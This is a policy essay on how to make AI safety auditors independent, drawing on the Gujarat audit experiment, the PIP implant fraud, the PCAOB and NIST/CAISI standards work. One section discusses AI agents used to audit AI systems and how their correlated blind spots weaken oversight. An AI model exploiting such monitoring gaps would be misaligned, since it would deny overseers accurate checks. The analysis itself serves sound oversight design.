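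Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report what happened when they and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
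- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the remeasurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers also remeasured a sample of them. Auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent were above it. Most of the reported readings were just under the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

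The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants they had been assigned to, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The fall came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of often cutting off a plant's power for an extreme violation but rarely for a small one. The size of the fall is less certain than the effect on reporting. It drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1 percent of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

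The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The package didn't reduce missing audits, as roughly 30 percent of plants in both groups filed no report. The experiment also ran for only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might have started colluding with the auditors.

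The study convinced the regulator. 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, reports that a revised audit scheme of January 2015 provided for random allocation of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks.

### What would carry over to AI

The choice of auditor and the fee would be the easiest parts to copy. A public body could collect money from all frontier developers, set a fee that covers the real work and assign auditors by lottery. Even with only four developers and three competent auditors, this would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. But auditors would spend weeks learning how each company works, and a yearly lottery would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex audits.

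Gujarat's rechecks are harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe. A second AI auditor can rerun a fixed test on the same version of a model, but an adequacy assessment depends on judgment. If two assessors' pay depended on agreeing, each would learn to give whatever opinion it expected from the other. It would be better to recheck the facts behind the opinion, such as whether the logs contain what the auditor reported or whether a patched jailbreak still works.

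Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator punished the worst offenders. In Illinois, an honest report would have a similar effect only if it revealed a violation that the attorney general could take to court.

There are also too few frontier developers to repeat the experiment with them. New York's hiring audits would suit the experiment much better, because they cover many employers and use a formula whose results a second auditor can recalculate.

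### The breast implants that passed every audit

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants with European certification. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In October 2002, PIP began filling implants with a different silicone gel from the one in its approved design. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. Health authorities advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. Criminal courts later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

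The evidence was in PIP's purchasing records. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. It deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the database but never faked purchases of the approved gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel when they knew an audit was coming.

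TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) defends the company on the grounds that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test implants, and that the criminal courts had found TÜV was itself a victim of the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice had partly supported this defence in 2017, when it ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once there are signs that a product may break the rules.

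The French court decided that the missing gel purchases were such a sign and upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance. But it overturned the damages award and sent that question to another court. The lower court had blamed TÜV for certified implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began.

According to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017), the case influenced the EU's revision of its medical device rules. The new rules require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

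The PIP case is weaker evidence than it may seem that auditors are lenient with companies that pay them. PIP paid TÜV, but the French court faulted TÜV for checks it didn't make and did not find that it had been lenient to keep PIP's business. A government-appointed auditor could also have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and never compared PIP's purchases with its production.

An AI auditor could make a similar comparison. If Norvale gives test results for six models to its auditor, but its chips did enough work to train nine, the auditor should ask about the other three. Brundage and colleagues call this "compute accounting". The method is technically difficult, and they expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to accept most claims about computing power without checking them.

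### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial ties | An auditor who gains when the client's shares rise | The wish to be hired again |
| Fee not tied to the result | Direct payment for a good report | The wish to be hired again |
| Waiting period before changing jobs | Favours to a likely future employer | Fewer experts willing to become auditors |
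| Rotation | A long, comfortable relationship with one client | The company still picks the next auditor |
| Assignment by a third body | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Pressure on the body that assigns |
| Pooled funding | Dependence on one client's fees | Dependence on whoever controls the pool |
| Liability | Careless work, if victims can prove it | Long delays, and auditors too small to pay |

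The first three are cheap and worth having, but they don't change who chooses the auditor. Gujarat already had rotation, and its auditors still filed false reports. Assignment and pooled funding are better supported by evidence, at least when combined with rechecks.

Holding an auditor liable is slow. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports an award to 13 women, averaging 16,555 euros each, almost 13 years after the fraud came to light. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) records that the court rejected 6,205 other claimants because their documents didn't establish that they had the certified model. Proving which AI model contributed to a disaster could be harder still, and an evaluation organisation with a few dozen staff couldn't compensate the victims of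 a billion-dollar disaster.

Another common rule limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields usually set the limit at 10 or 15 percent, which may be unworkable for frontier AI. An auditor that earned all its income in equal fees from four frontier developers would get 25 percent from each, and it would need at least seven such clients to stay under 15 percent. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit or using auditors who also do other work.

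They also list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy, but don't recommend one because there is so little evidence. In January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year.

An auditor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR wasn't paid for its study of Anthropic, but it needs developers' goodwill to see their next models. Buck Shlegeris calls this dependence "pretty concerning", though he adds that Redwood Research could survive being shut out because it doesn't rely much on official relationships with developers. Most specialist evaluators rely on those relationships more, so a legal right of access would help them more than a different source of funding.

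### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would choose and pay auditors in place of the developers. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary, and supervise them under direct government oversight. Fees from developers that opt in would fund the system and help new audit firms get started.

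Garcia and Siegel Singh would prefer not to rely on an ordinary independent agency because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened such agencies' expertise and political independence. They would have private auditors do the technical work, so that less of it depends on who runs the government.

The proposal would copy two important parts of the Gujarat system, assignment and pooled pay. Its weakness is that joining is voluntary, so developers that expect bad audits could stay out, and a large developer that disliked its auditor could threaten to withdraw its fees. A law could solve this by requiring every large developer to use the clearinghouse. Political pressure is harder to deal with, because a government that can influence an agency can probably influence a federal clearinghouse too. The assignments would be easier to defend if they came from a public lottery among qualified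 auditors.

### Three grades of independence

Besides money, an auditor's tools can compromise an audit. Auditors increasingly use AI agents to search records and test controls, and an agent built on the same model as the system it checks may have the same blind spots. The protocol *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

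| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditing AI runs on | What evidence it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider or operator could alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so later changes show |
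| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from secure hardware that can prove which code produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 if it used the company's own model to read the company's account of events. If a company won't disclose what its system runs on, the middle grade can't exceed 1. A named person, never an AI system, must sign the audit opinion.

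The reasoning behind the middle column is simple probability. Suppose a system and its auditor each miss 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 1 percent of the time. With a correlation ρ between their misses, the chance is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

At a correlation of ρ = 0.44, this is about 5 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive that correlation from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent judges. They warn that the figure may not apply to audits.

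They also modelled several auditing arrangements. An outside firm that used the company's own model family caught and reported 8.9 percent of the faults it was worst at finding. The figure for an internal team with unrelated AI tools and tamper-proof records was 51.6 percent, even though it was assumed to report only 60 percent of what it found. These numbers come from assumptions, not measurements, and leave out anything the human auditors might find themselves. They are a reason to ask which AI models an auditor's tools run on, but not a reason to prefer internal audits.

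Existing laws mostly deal with the first column. New York's hiring law and the Illinois rules on financial interests both define independence by the auditor's relationship with the company. An Illinois auditor would usually get a 2 for control, because the developer pays it, but only a 1 overall if it relied on logs that the developer could edit. METR's use of Anthropic's models to analyse Anthropic's data raises a similar concern, although METR's staff drew their own conclusions.

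### Who is left if the insiders are excluded?

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Many experts in the field own shares in the developers, often because they used to work there. Evaluation organisations depend on philanthropy and on payments from developers, and a donation also creates a conflict of interest if the donor has invested in the company being audited.

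A strict rule could exclude all of these people, but Brundage and colleagues reply that this might leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members own shares if they disclose them. A recent employee of the company could do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could be hired as auditors, so they have an interest in a rule that keeps existing experts eligible.

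The case for exempting auditors from independence rules is convincing for specialists. Very few people can judge whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and an auditor who lacks that knowledge is not much use, even with no conflicts of interest. The case is less convincing for the lead auditor, who needs to weigh evidence and resist pressure but can hire people with the rarer technical skills. Any exemption should have an end date, because the shortage of specialists may not last.

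The Gujarat results are somewhat encouraging, because the same audit firms became much more honest when somebody other than the audited company hired, paid and checked them. But they were measuring pollution, and most of them probably knew when a figure was false. An AI expert who spent five years at a developer may sincerely believe that its safeguards are good, and assigning auditors by lottery or paying them a flat fee won't change that. For these judgments, it would help to include at least one assessor without such ties and to publish any disagreement.

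## Would an oversight board like the one for company accounts work for AI?

The Gujarat reforms that made auditors more honest included independent rechecks of their work. In the United States, a permanent body, the PCAOB, has rechecked the work of company auditors for more than 20 years. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI. The PCAOB's record suggests that inspection improves audits, but its inspectors rely on accounting rules that have no equivalent in AI, and on a government that wants them to be strict.

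### Who does what

Suppose a listed company has sold $10 million of machines but not yet delivered them, and wants to count the money as this year's revenue. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit, writes the rule on when a sale counts as revenue. The company's executives apply the rule and certify the accounts. A private audit firm then tests a sample of sales, perhaps by looking for signed delivery notes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards on how much evidence the audit firm needs, and its inspectors may later check the firm's files to see whether it examined the delivery notes.

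The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, oversees both bodies. It recognises FASB's rules as "generally accepted" and approves the PCAOB's rules, standards and budget, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a study of AI accountability by NTIA, a US telecommunications agency.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a non-profit corporation that Congress created. It registers and disciplines audit firms. It also inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

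### Enron and the end of self-regulation

Congress could have created such a body a generation earlier. In 1978 Representative John Moss proposed an organisation under the SEC to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. His bill failed, and the profession kept its own system, in which large firms reviewed each other.

Under that system, Deloitte gave the audit firm Arthur Andersen a clean review within weeks of Enron, an Andersen client, going bankrupt in December 2001. Enron, an energy trading company, had used partnerships to keep large debts out of its accounts, which Andersen had approved. In 2000, Andersen earned slightly more from its other work for Enron than from the audit. Its staff later shredded Enron documents. WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. A month later, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which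 created the PCAOB.

The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that the American reporting system is "a child of crisis". Supporters of a board for AI want one before a comparable disaster, when political support is harder to find and nobody knows exactly which failure to guard against.

### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB's best-known figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) and *Three from the PCAOB*, an SEC commissioner's 2024 statement, give the rates for all inspected firms.

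| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

These rates probably overstate the problem across all audits, because the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects for their risk. A deficiency also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the CAQ, which represents the audit profession, counts only one restatement (a correction of published accounts) among the 312 audits inspected at these six firms in 2025.

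An audit firm that never checks delivery notes will approve honest and dishonest companies alike. In 2023, almost half of the inspected audits of company accounts fell short, even though the profession has exams, detailed rules and two decades of inspections. AI auditors have none of these and would probably do worse at first.

The improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, finds it implausible, as he explains in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The combined rate for the Big Four (the first four firms in the table) fell from 20 percent to 8 percent, whereas earlier trends would have brought it to between 14 and 17 percent. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000. His calculation treats the inspected audits as a random sample, which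 they are not, but luck still seems an unlikely explanation.

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed some of the inspectors' findings. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report. All four reports had the same date in 2025, but the 2026 reports were spread over nine weeks, and EY's came last. The PCAOB's new chairman used to work at EY, as did the SEC official who can rule on appeals.

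Kramer admits he is speculating, because the law keeps the drafts secret. The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, says the board is studying the causes of the improvement. Audits elsewhere do not show the same trend. In a survey by an international group of audit regulators, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. American firms may have improved more than firms elsewhere, or American inspectors may have become less strict.

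A board for AI could reduce this kind of doubt by publishing the findings it drops after a challenge, with its reasons. It would have to leave out some security details, but it could at least publish the number of dropped findings.

### Does inspection improve audits?

Deficiency rates can't answer this question, because they depend on how strict the inspectors are. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) instead compared foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could inspect some of these firms but not others, because some governments did not allow inspections on their territory. The firms it could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings.

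Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff (2017) later found that foreign auditors gained market share after the PCAOB published inspection reports on them, which suggests that clients value the inspections. These studies are the best reason to expect that inspections would make AI auditors more careful, but the auditors in them knew which accounting rules their clients had to follow.

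Inspecting audit firms is fairly cheap. Fees from listed companies and brokers cover most of the board's $350m budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The audits cost companies far more. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of 13 percent in the first year a company's auditor had to check its financial controls. The burden was heavier for smaller companies relative to their size. Large AI developers could easily afford such a rise, though small audit firms might struggle with the rules.

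### The critics and the attempt to abolish the board

In a 2024 statement, the commissioner argued against a strict board. The commissioner thought the PCAOB, under its chair at the time, Erica Williams, was writing new standards too fast and paying too little attention to public comments and costs. The PCAOB also wanted to punish individuals whose negligence contributed to a firm's violation, whereas before it had to show they were reckless. It expected only two or three extra cases a year from this change and accepted that some firms might stop auditing listed companies. The commissioner thought fear of punishment would drive people out of a profession already short of recruits. The number of people taking the accountancy exams had fallen by about a third between 2016 and 2022.

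Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* shows how much stricter the board had become. Penalties under Williams totaled $83 million, 76 percent of all penalties in the board's 23-year history.

The point about recruits matters more for AI, because outside safety evaluators are scarce. A board that threatened to fine them for honest misjudgments could drive many of them to the developers, which pay better. It would be safer to punish auditors only for making false statements, hiding conflicts of interest or claiming to have done work they didn't do.

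In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Williams was forced out in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and that penalties halved to about $17.6 million.

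The new leadership took over in February 2026 and has changed the agenda:

- Logothetis set out plans to revamp inspections and a new standard on firms' quality controls, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. The board amended the standard in September.
- The board decided to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.
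- It asked for public comments on its standard-setting plans for the first time, according to Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*.
- It created five specialised enforcement units in November, according to the PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates*.

The change to inspections probably matters most. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) says the board plans to base them on the safeguards firms use to ensure quality, and that many firms support this. One firm, RSM, wants inspectors to focus more on auditors' judgment in critical areas and less on "documentation formalities". This is fair if inspectors spend their time on missing signatures. But a firm's staff may ignore an excellent procedure for checking delivery notes, and inspectors will discover this only if they open the files of particular audits.

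These events also show that making a board a separate corporation gives it little protection from political pressure. The PCAOB doesn't depend on Congress for its money, but the SEC approves its budget and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, can remove its members at will. An AI board would be similarly exposed if a government department controlled its budget and appointments. Fixed terms and a fee set by law would help, though a later Congress could repeal both.

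### A board that only writes standards

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a narrower body that would write and update audit standards and advise auditors on new cases, but not inspect or punish them. Manheim and colleagues liken it more to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) than to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

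They start from the view that fixed standards for AI can do harm. ChatGPT gained new underlying models, image recognition and image generation within about a year, so an audit standard written for its launch would soon have missed much of what it could do. If a rule sets a numerical limit on bias and reducing bias costs money, companies will tend to stop just inside the limit.

A permanent board could respond to such problems as they appeared. It would set broad principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, and add minimum rules and guidance for particular cases. FASB gives similar guidance when accountants ask how to treat a new kind of transaction. Manheim and colleagues want audits to cover the whole development process and the company's safety culture as well as the finished model. They also want companies, auditors, regulators and people harmed by AI to take part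 in the board's work.

They also want auditors to report safety failures that the developer has already fixed, because a failure reveals something about how the company works. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, the PCAOB's criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages repairs, but clients can't tell a firm that never had a problem from one that fixed it in time.

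A permanent board can still be slow. In 2024 the PCAOB was still replacing "interim" standards adopted when it began work two decades earlier, and when it sped up, critics accused it of rushing. Broad principles also bring back the problem with the EU's platform audits, in which companies decided for themselves what "timely" meant.

FASB writes the rules that company accounts must follow, not the rules for auditing them, so comparing it with Manheim and colleagues' board hides a larger gap. Their board would tell auditors how to find out what a model does, and leave lawmakers and regulators to decide what a model may do. That division of labour is sensible, but even if the board did its job perfectly, auditors could still have no standard to use in an adequacy assessment.

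### Methods and licences from accounting

PwC told NTIA that financial reporting provides a "valuable skeleton" for AI accountability. PwC sells audits, so it would gain if governments agreed, but one of the profession's methods is worth copying. In a financial audit, the company's managers first certify specific claims, and the auditor then tests them.

Norvale's executives might have to sign a statement that staff tested every model trained last year with its refusals switched off. The auditor would then look for an untested model. A false statement is much easier to prove and punish than a weak safety policy. NTIA also lists a suggestion that publicly traded companies should assess their controls over AI risk every year and have an auditor check the assessment. Such a rule would not cover privately held developers.

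Licensing is harder to copy. American accountants must pass exams and gain experience before a state board licenses them, and they can lose their licence for a serious breach. For *Going pro?* (2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 specialists in AI assurance about turning their field into a profession. The interviewees broadly agreed that the work requires technical, legal and risk management knowledge, and that one person is unlikely to be expert in all three.

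They agreed much less about who should be in charge. Nearly all saw some benefit in certifying auditors, but they disagreed about who should do it, and many suggested their own organisation. They were similarly divided over who should write the standards.

Some interviewees doubted that a certificate would mean much. One said that some certifications "just look nice". Another thought that experienced people didn't need one, in which case a certificate might mainly identify beginners. The skills auditors need also change quickly. One specialist said the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so an exam on chatbots would be poor preparation for auditing agents.

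Groves and colleagues reasonably conclude that certification should have separate tracks for different kinds of work. Fifteen interviews can't establish what the whole field thinks, though, and several interviewees had a stake in the answer. A licence makes most sense for the lead auditor, who needs to know about evidence, independence and honest reporting, subjects that change slowly. A virologist who spends two weeks testing a model on pathogens shouldn't have to pass the same exam.

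### Where the comparison breaks down

Accounting auditors check companies against shared standards. They can say that undelivered machines don't count as revenue because the Financial Accounting Standards Board has written a rule about it. An AI auditor in Illinois will mostly check a developer against the developer's own framework, as if each company wrote its own definition of revenue.

Company accounts also contain many estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Auditors often test these estimates poorly, and this was among the most common deficiencies at both BDO and Grant Thornton. But their method is clear. They check the data, question the assumptions and compare last year's estimate with what happened. An AI auditor could check the data and question the assumptions behind a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk, but could not compare the estimate with what happened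 unless there was a catastrophe. Even then, one event would be weak evidence of whether the estimate had been reasonable.

Accounts for a past year also don't change, so an inspector in 2026 can reopen the file on a company's 2025 accounts and examine the same invoices. But a developer may update or withdraw an AI model before an inspector reviews its audit. A board would have to require developers to keep the audited version, along with its tools and settings, until the inspection was over.

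An oversight board for AI might also have too few audits to compare auditors or spot trends. In 2025 the PCAOB examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms, which is enough to do both. If there are four frontier developers with one audit each, a single bad audit moves the deficiency rate from 0 to 25 percent. PCAOB reports don't name the audited companies, but readers could easily guess which of four developers a report was about. The board might also hesitate to ban an auditor if only three were competent. Accounting has a similar problem, because the Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the American market by value. However, a small field would allow inspectors to examine every audit.

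The biggest difference is who suffers when an audit fails. False accounts hurt investors, who can measure their losses in the share price and sue the company and sometimes its auditor. Investors also want reliable accounts before they buy, so companies have a reason to pay for a credible audit. Someone who dies in an engineered epidemic may never have dealt with the developer whose model helped cause it, and the developer's shareholders may profit from a lenient audit that lets it release a product sooner.

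A board for AI would therefore need members who speak for the public, because the people who pay for the audits won't. Even investors, who are rich and well organised, are losing their dedicated office at the PCAOB.

### Which powers would work now

The lack of agreed safety requirements rules out some of the PCAOB's powers, but not most of them.

| Power | Could an AI board use it now? |
|---|---|
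| Register auditors | Yes |
| Enforce independence rules | Yes, with exceptions for scarce specialists |
| Inspect auditors' files | Yes, if inspectors can see developers' secrets securely |
| Punish false reports and invented work | Yes |
| Write audit standards | Partly: records, repeated tests, and disclosure of access and time |
| Decide whether the evidence was sufficient | Only for narrow claims, such as whether a company ran a test |
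| Overrule an opinion that a model is safe enough | No |

Suppose an inspector opens the file on Norvale's compliance audit. The auditor reported reviewing test results for all six of last year's releases, but the file contains results for only five. The inspector can record a deficiency without judging how dangerous the models are.

The inspector then turns to an adequacy assessment of Norvale's safeguards. The assessor concluded that the safeguards were good enough after specialists had found 29 flaws and Norvale had repaired 26. The inspector can use time sheets and test logs to check that the specialists did the work, that they had the expertise the report describes, and that the report lists all 29 flaws. But nobody has decided how many unrepaired flaws are too many, so the inspector can't say whether the conclusion was right.

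Inspectors who read every file would also learn how different auditors handle the same question, such as how many attempts to allow before deciding that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A board could turn the best of these practices into audit standards and publish the disagreements for lawmakers to settle. Illinois could start these inspections before anyone agrees on what a safe model is. Its auditors will have files starting in 2028, but the state has not assigned any public body to read them routinely.

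## What can NIST and the technical standards committees do?

Inspectors could start reading AI auditors' files in 2028, but they would have few agreed rules to check those files against. NIST and the international standards committees write such rules in many other fields.

NIST does the science, brings experts together and publishes the result, and other bodies enforce it. For example, its handbook on measuring devices allows a fuel pump in service to be off by 6 cubic inches, or about half a percent, when an inspector draws five gallons. NIST can't fine a station that cheats, but most states have adopted the handbook as law, and their inspectors test the pumps and shut down bad ones.

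This works partly because everyone agrees on what a gallon is. AI risk has no agreed unit, so NIST has to develop ways to measure it while others are already asking for a standard.

### A framework that is hard to fail

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It has four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (identify the risks), measure (test for them) and manage (act on the results). These break down into 72 outcomes.

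To meet two of the outcomes, an organisation has to decide how much risk it will tolerate, write that down, and show that a system's remaining risk is within that limit. NIST doesn't set the limit itself, because a film recommender and a surgical robot need very different ones.

Norvale could record "fewer than 20 correct answers" as its tolerance for biological risk and show an auditor that every model met it. A critical auditor could point to another of the framework's outcomes, that organisations evaluate whether their tests work. Norvale could reply that the framework is not a checklist and that it chose to work on other outcomes. Both would be reading the framework correctly, so although it is useful to a company that wants to improve, it gives an auditor a poor basis for concluding that a company has failed.

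The framework can also be revised for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST is working on a new version.

### From frameworks to test methods

NIST's recent work is more useful to auditors, because much of it is about how to test.

| Document | Subject | Status |
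|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks on language models | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published |
| AI 200-2 | Designing an evaluation for a particular use | Draft; comments closed in October 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much AI helps people do a task | Draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

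AI 800-3 separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, according to Executive Gov, a news site on federal agencies. In programming tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, a new set of tasks could move a model's average much further than a rerun of the same ones. An auditor who makes the common mistake of reporting only the variation between reruns therefore makes the result look more certain than it is.

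SP 2400-801 concerns "uplift", the difference a model makes to what people can do. Norvale's 200 questions test the model alone. An uplift study might give 20 biology students a model and another 20 only a search engine, then set both groups the same laboratory planning task. If 14 students succeed with the model and 8 without it, the uplift is 30 percentage points. But with such small groups, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 59 points. A good standard would require testers to recruit enough people to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one.

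ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes AI 200-2 as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one test for everything. That suits a hospital with unusual patients, but it is less helpful to a customer comparing two developers, because they may have built different tests.

NIST acknowledges that this work is at an early stage, describing consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Anyone can comment on the drafts. Researchers at Princeton University, for example, submitted their findings on unreliable agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

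These are guides to testing, so an auditor could follow them all and still not know what score a safe model should get.

### CAISI's money and independence

NIST divides its AI work between its long-established Information Technology Laboratory and CAISI, which tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. By October 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, evaluates foreign models, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

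CAISI does this with very little money. IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that an experienced technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so the whole budget would pay for 43 such people, with nothing left for computing power. The president asked for $27 million for 2027, while IFP thinks CAISI needs up to $84 million to do everything the AI Action Plan assigned to it. The UK spends close to that upper figure on its own institute.

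Congress has moved slowly. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

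CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026, a new director lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The White House has since become more involved with the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring CAISI more attention and money.

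The same report found that CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and that members of Congress had been asking for an explanation since August. CAISI has continued to issue guidance on testing, such as the draft on uplift, but this is a poor substitute for the results, which outsiders need to judge whether CAISI tests well.

CAISI's findings may also have little influence inside the government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI had only a minor role when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. CAISI tested the new safeguards on Claude Fable 5, but the decision to restrict the model resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

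### How voluntary documents become binding

A voluntary document can gain legal force if a law cites it, a government requires it in contracts, a safe harbour rewards companies that follow it, or a court treats it as evidence of reasonable care.

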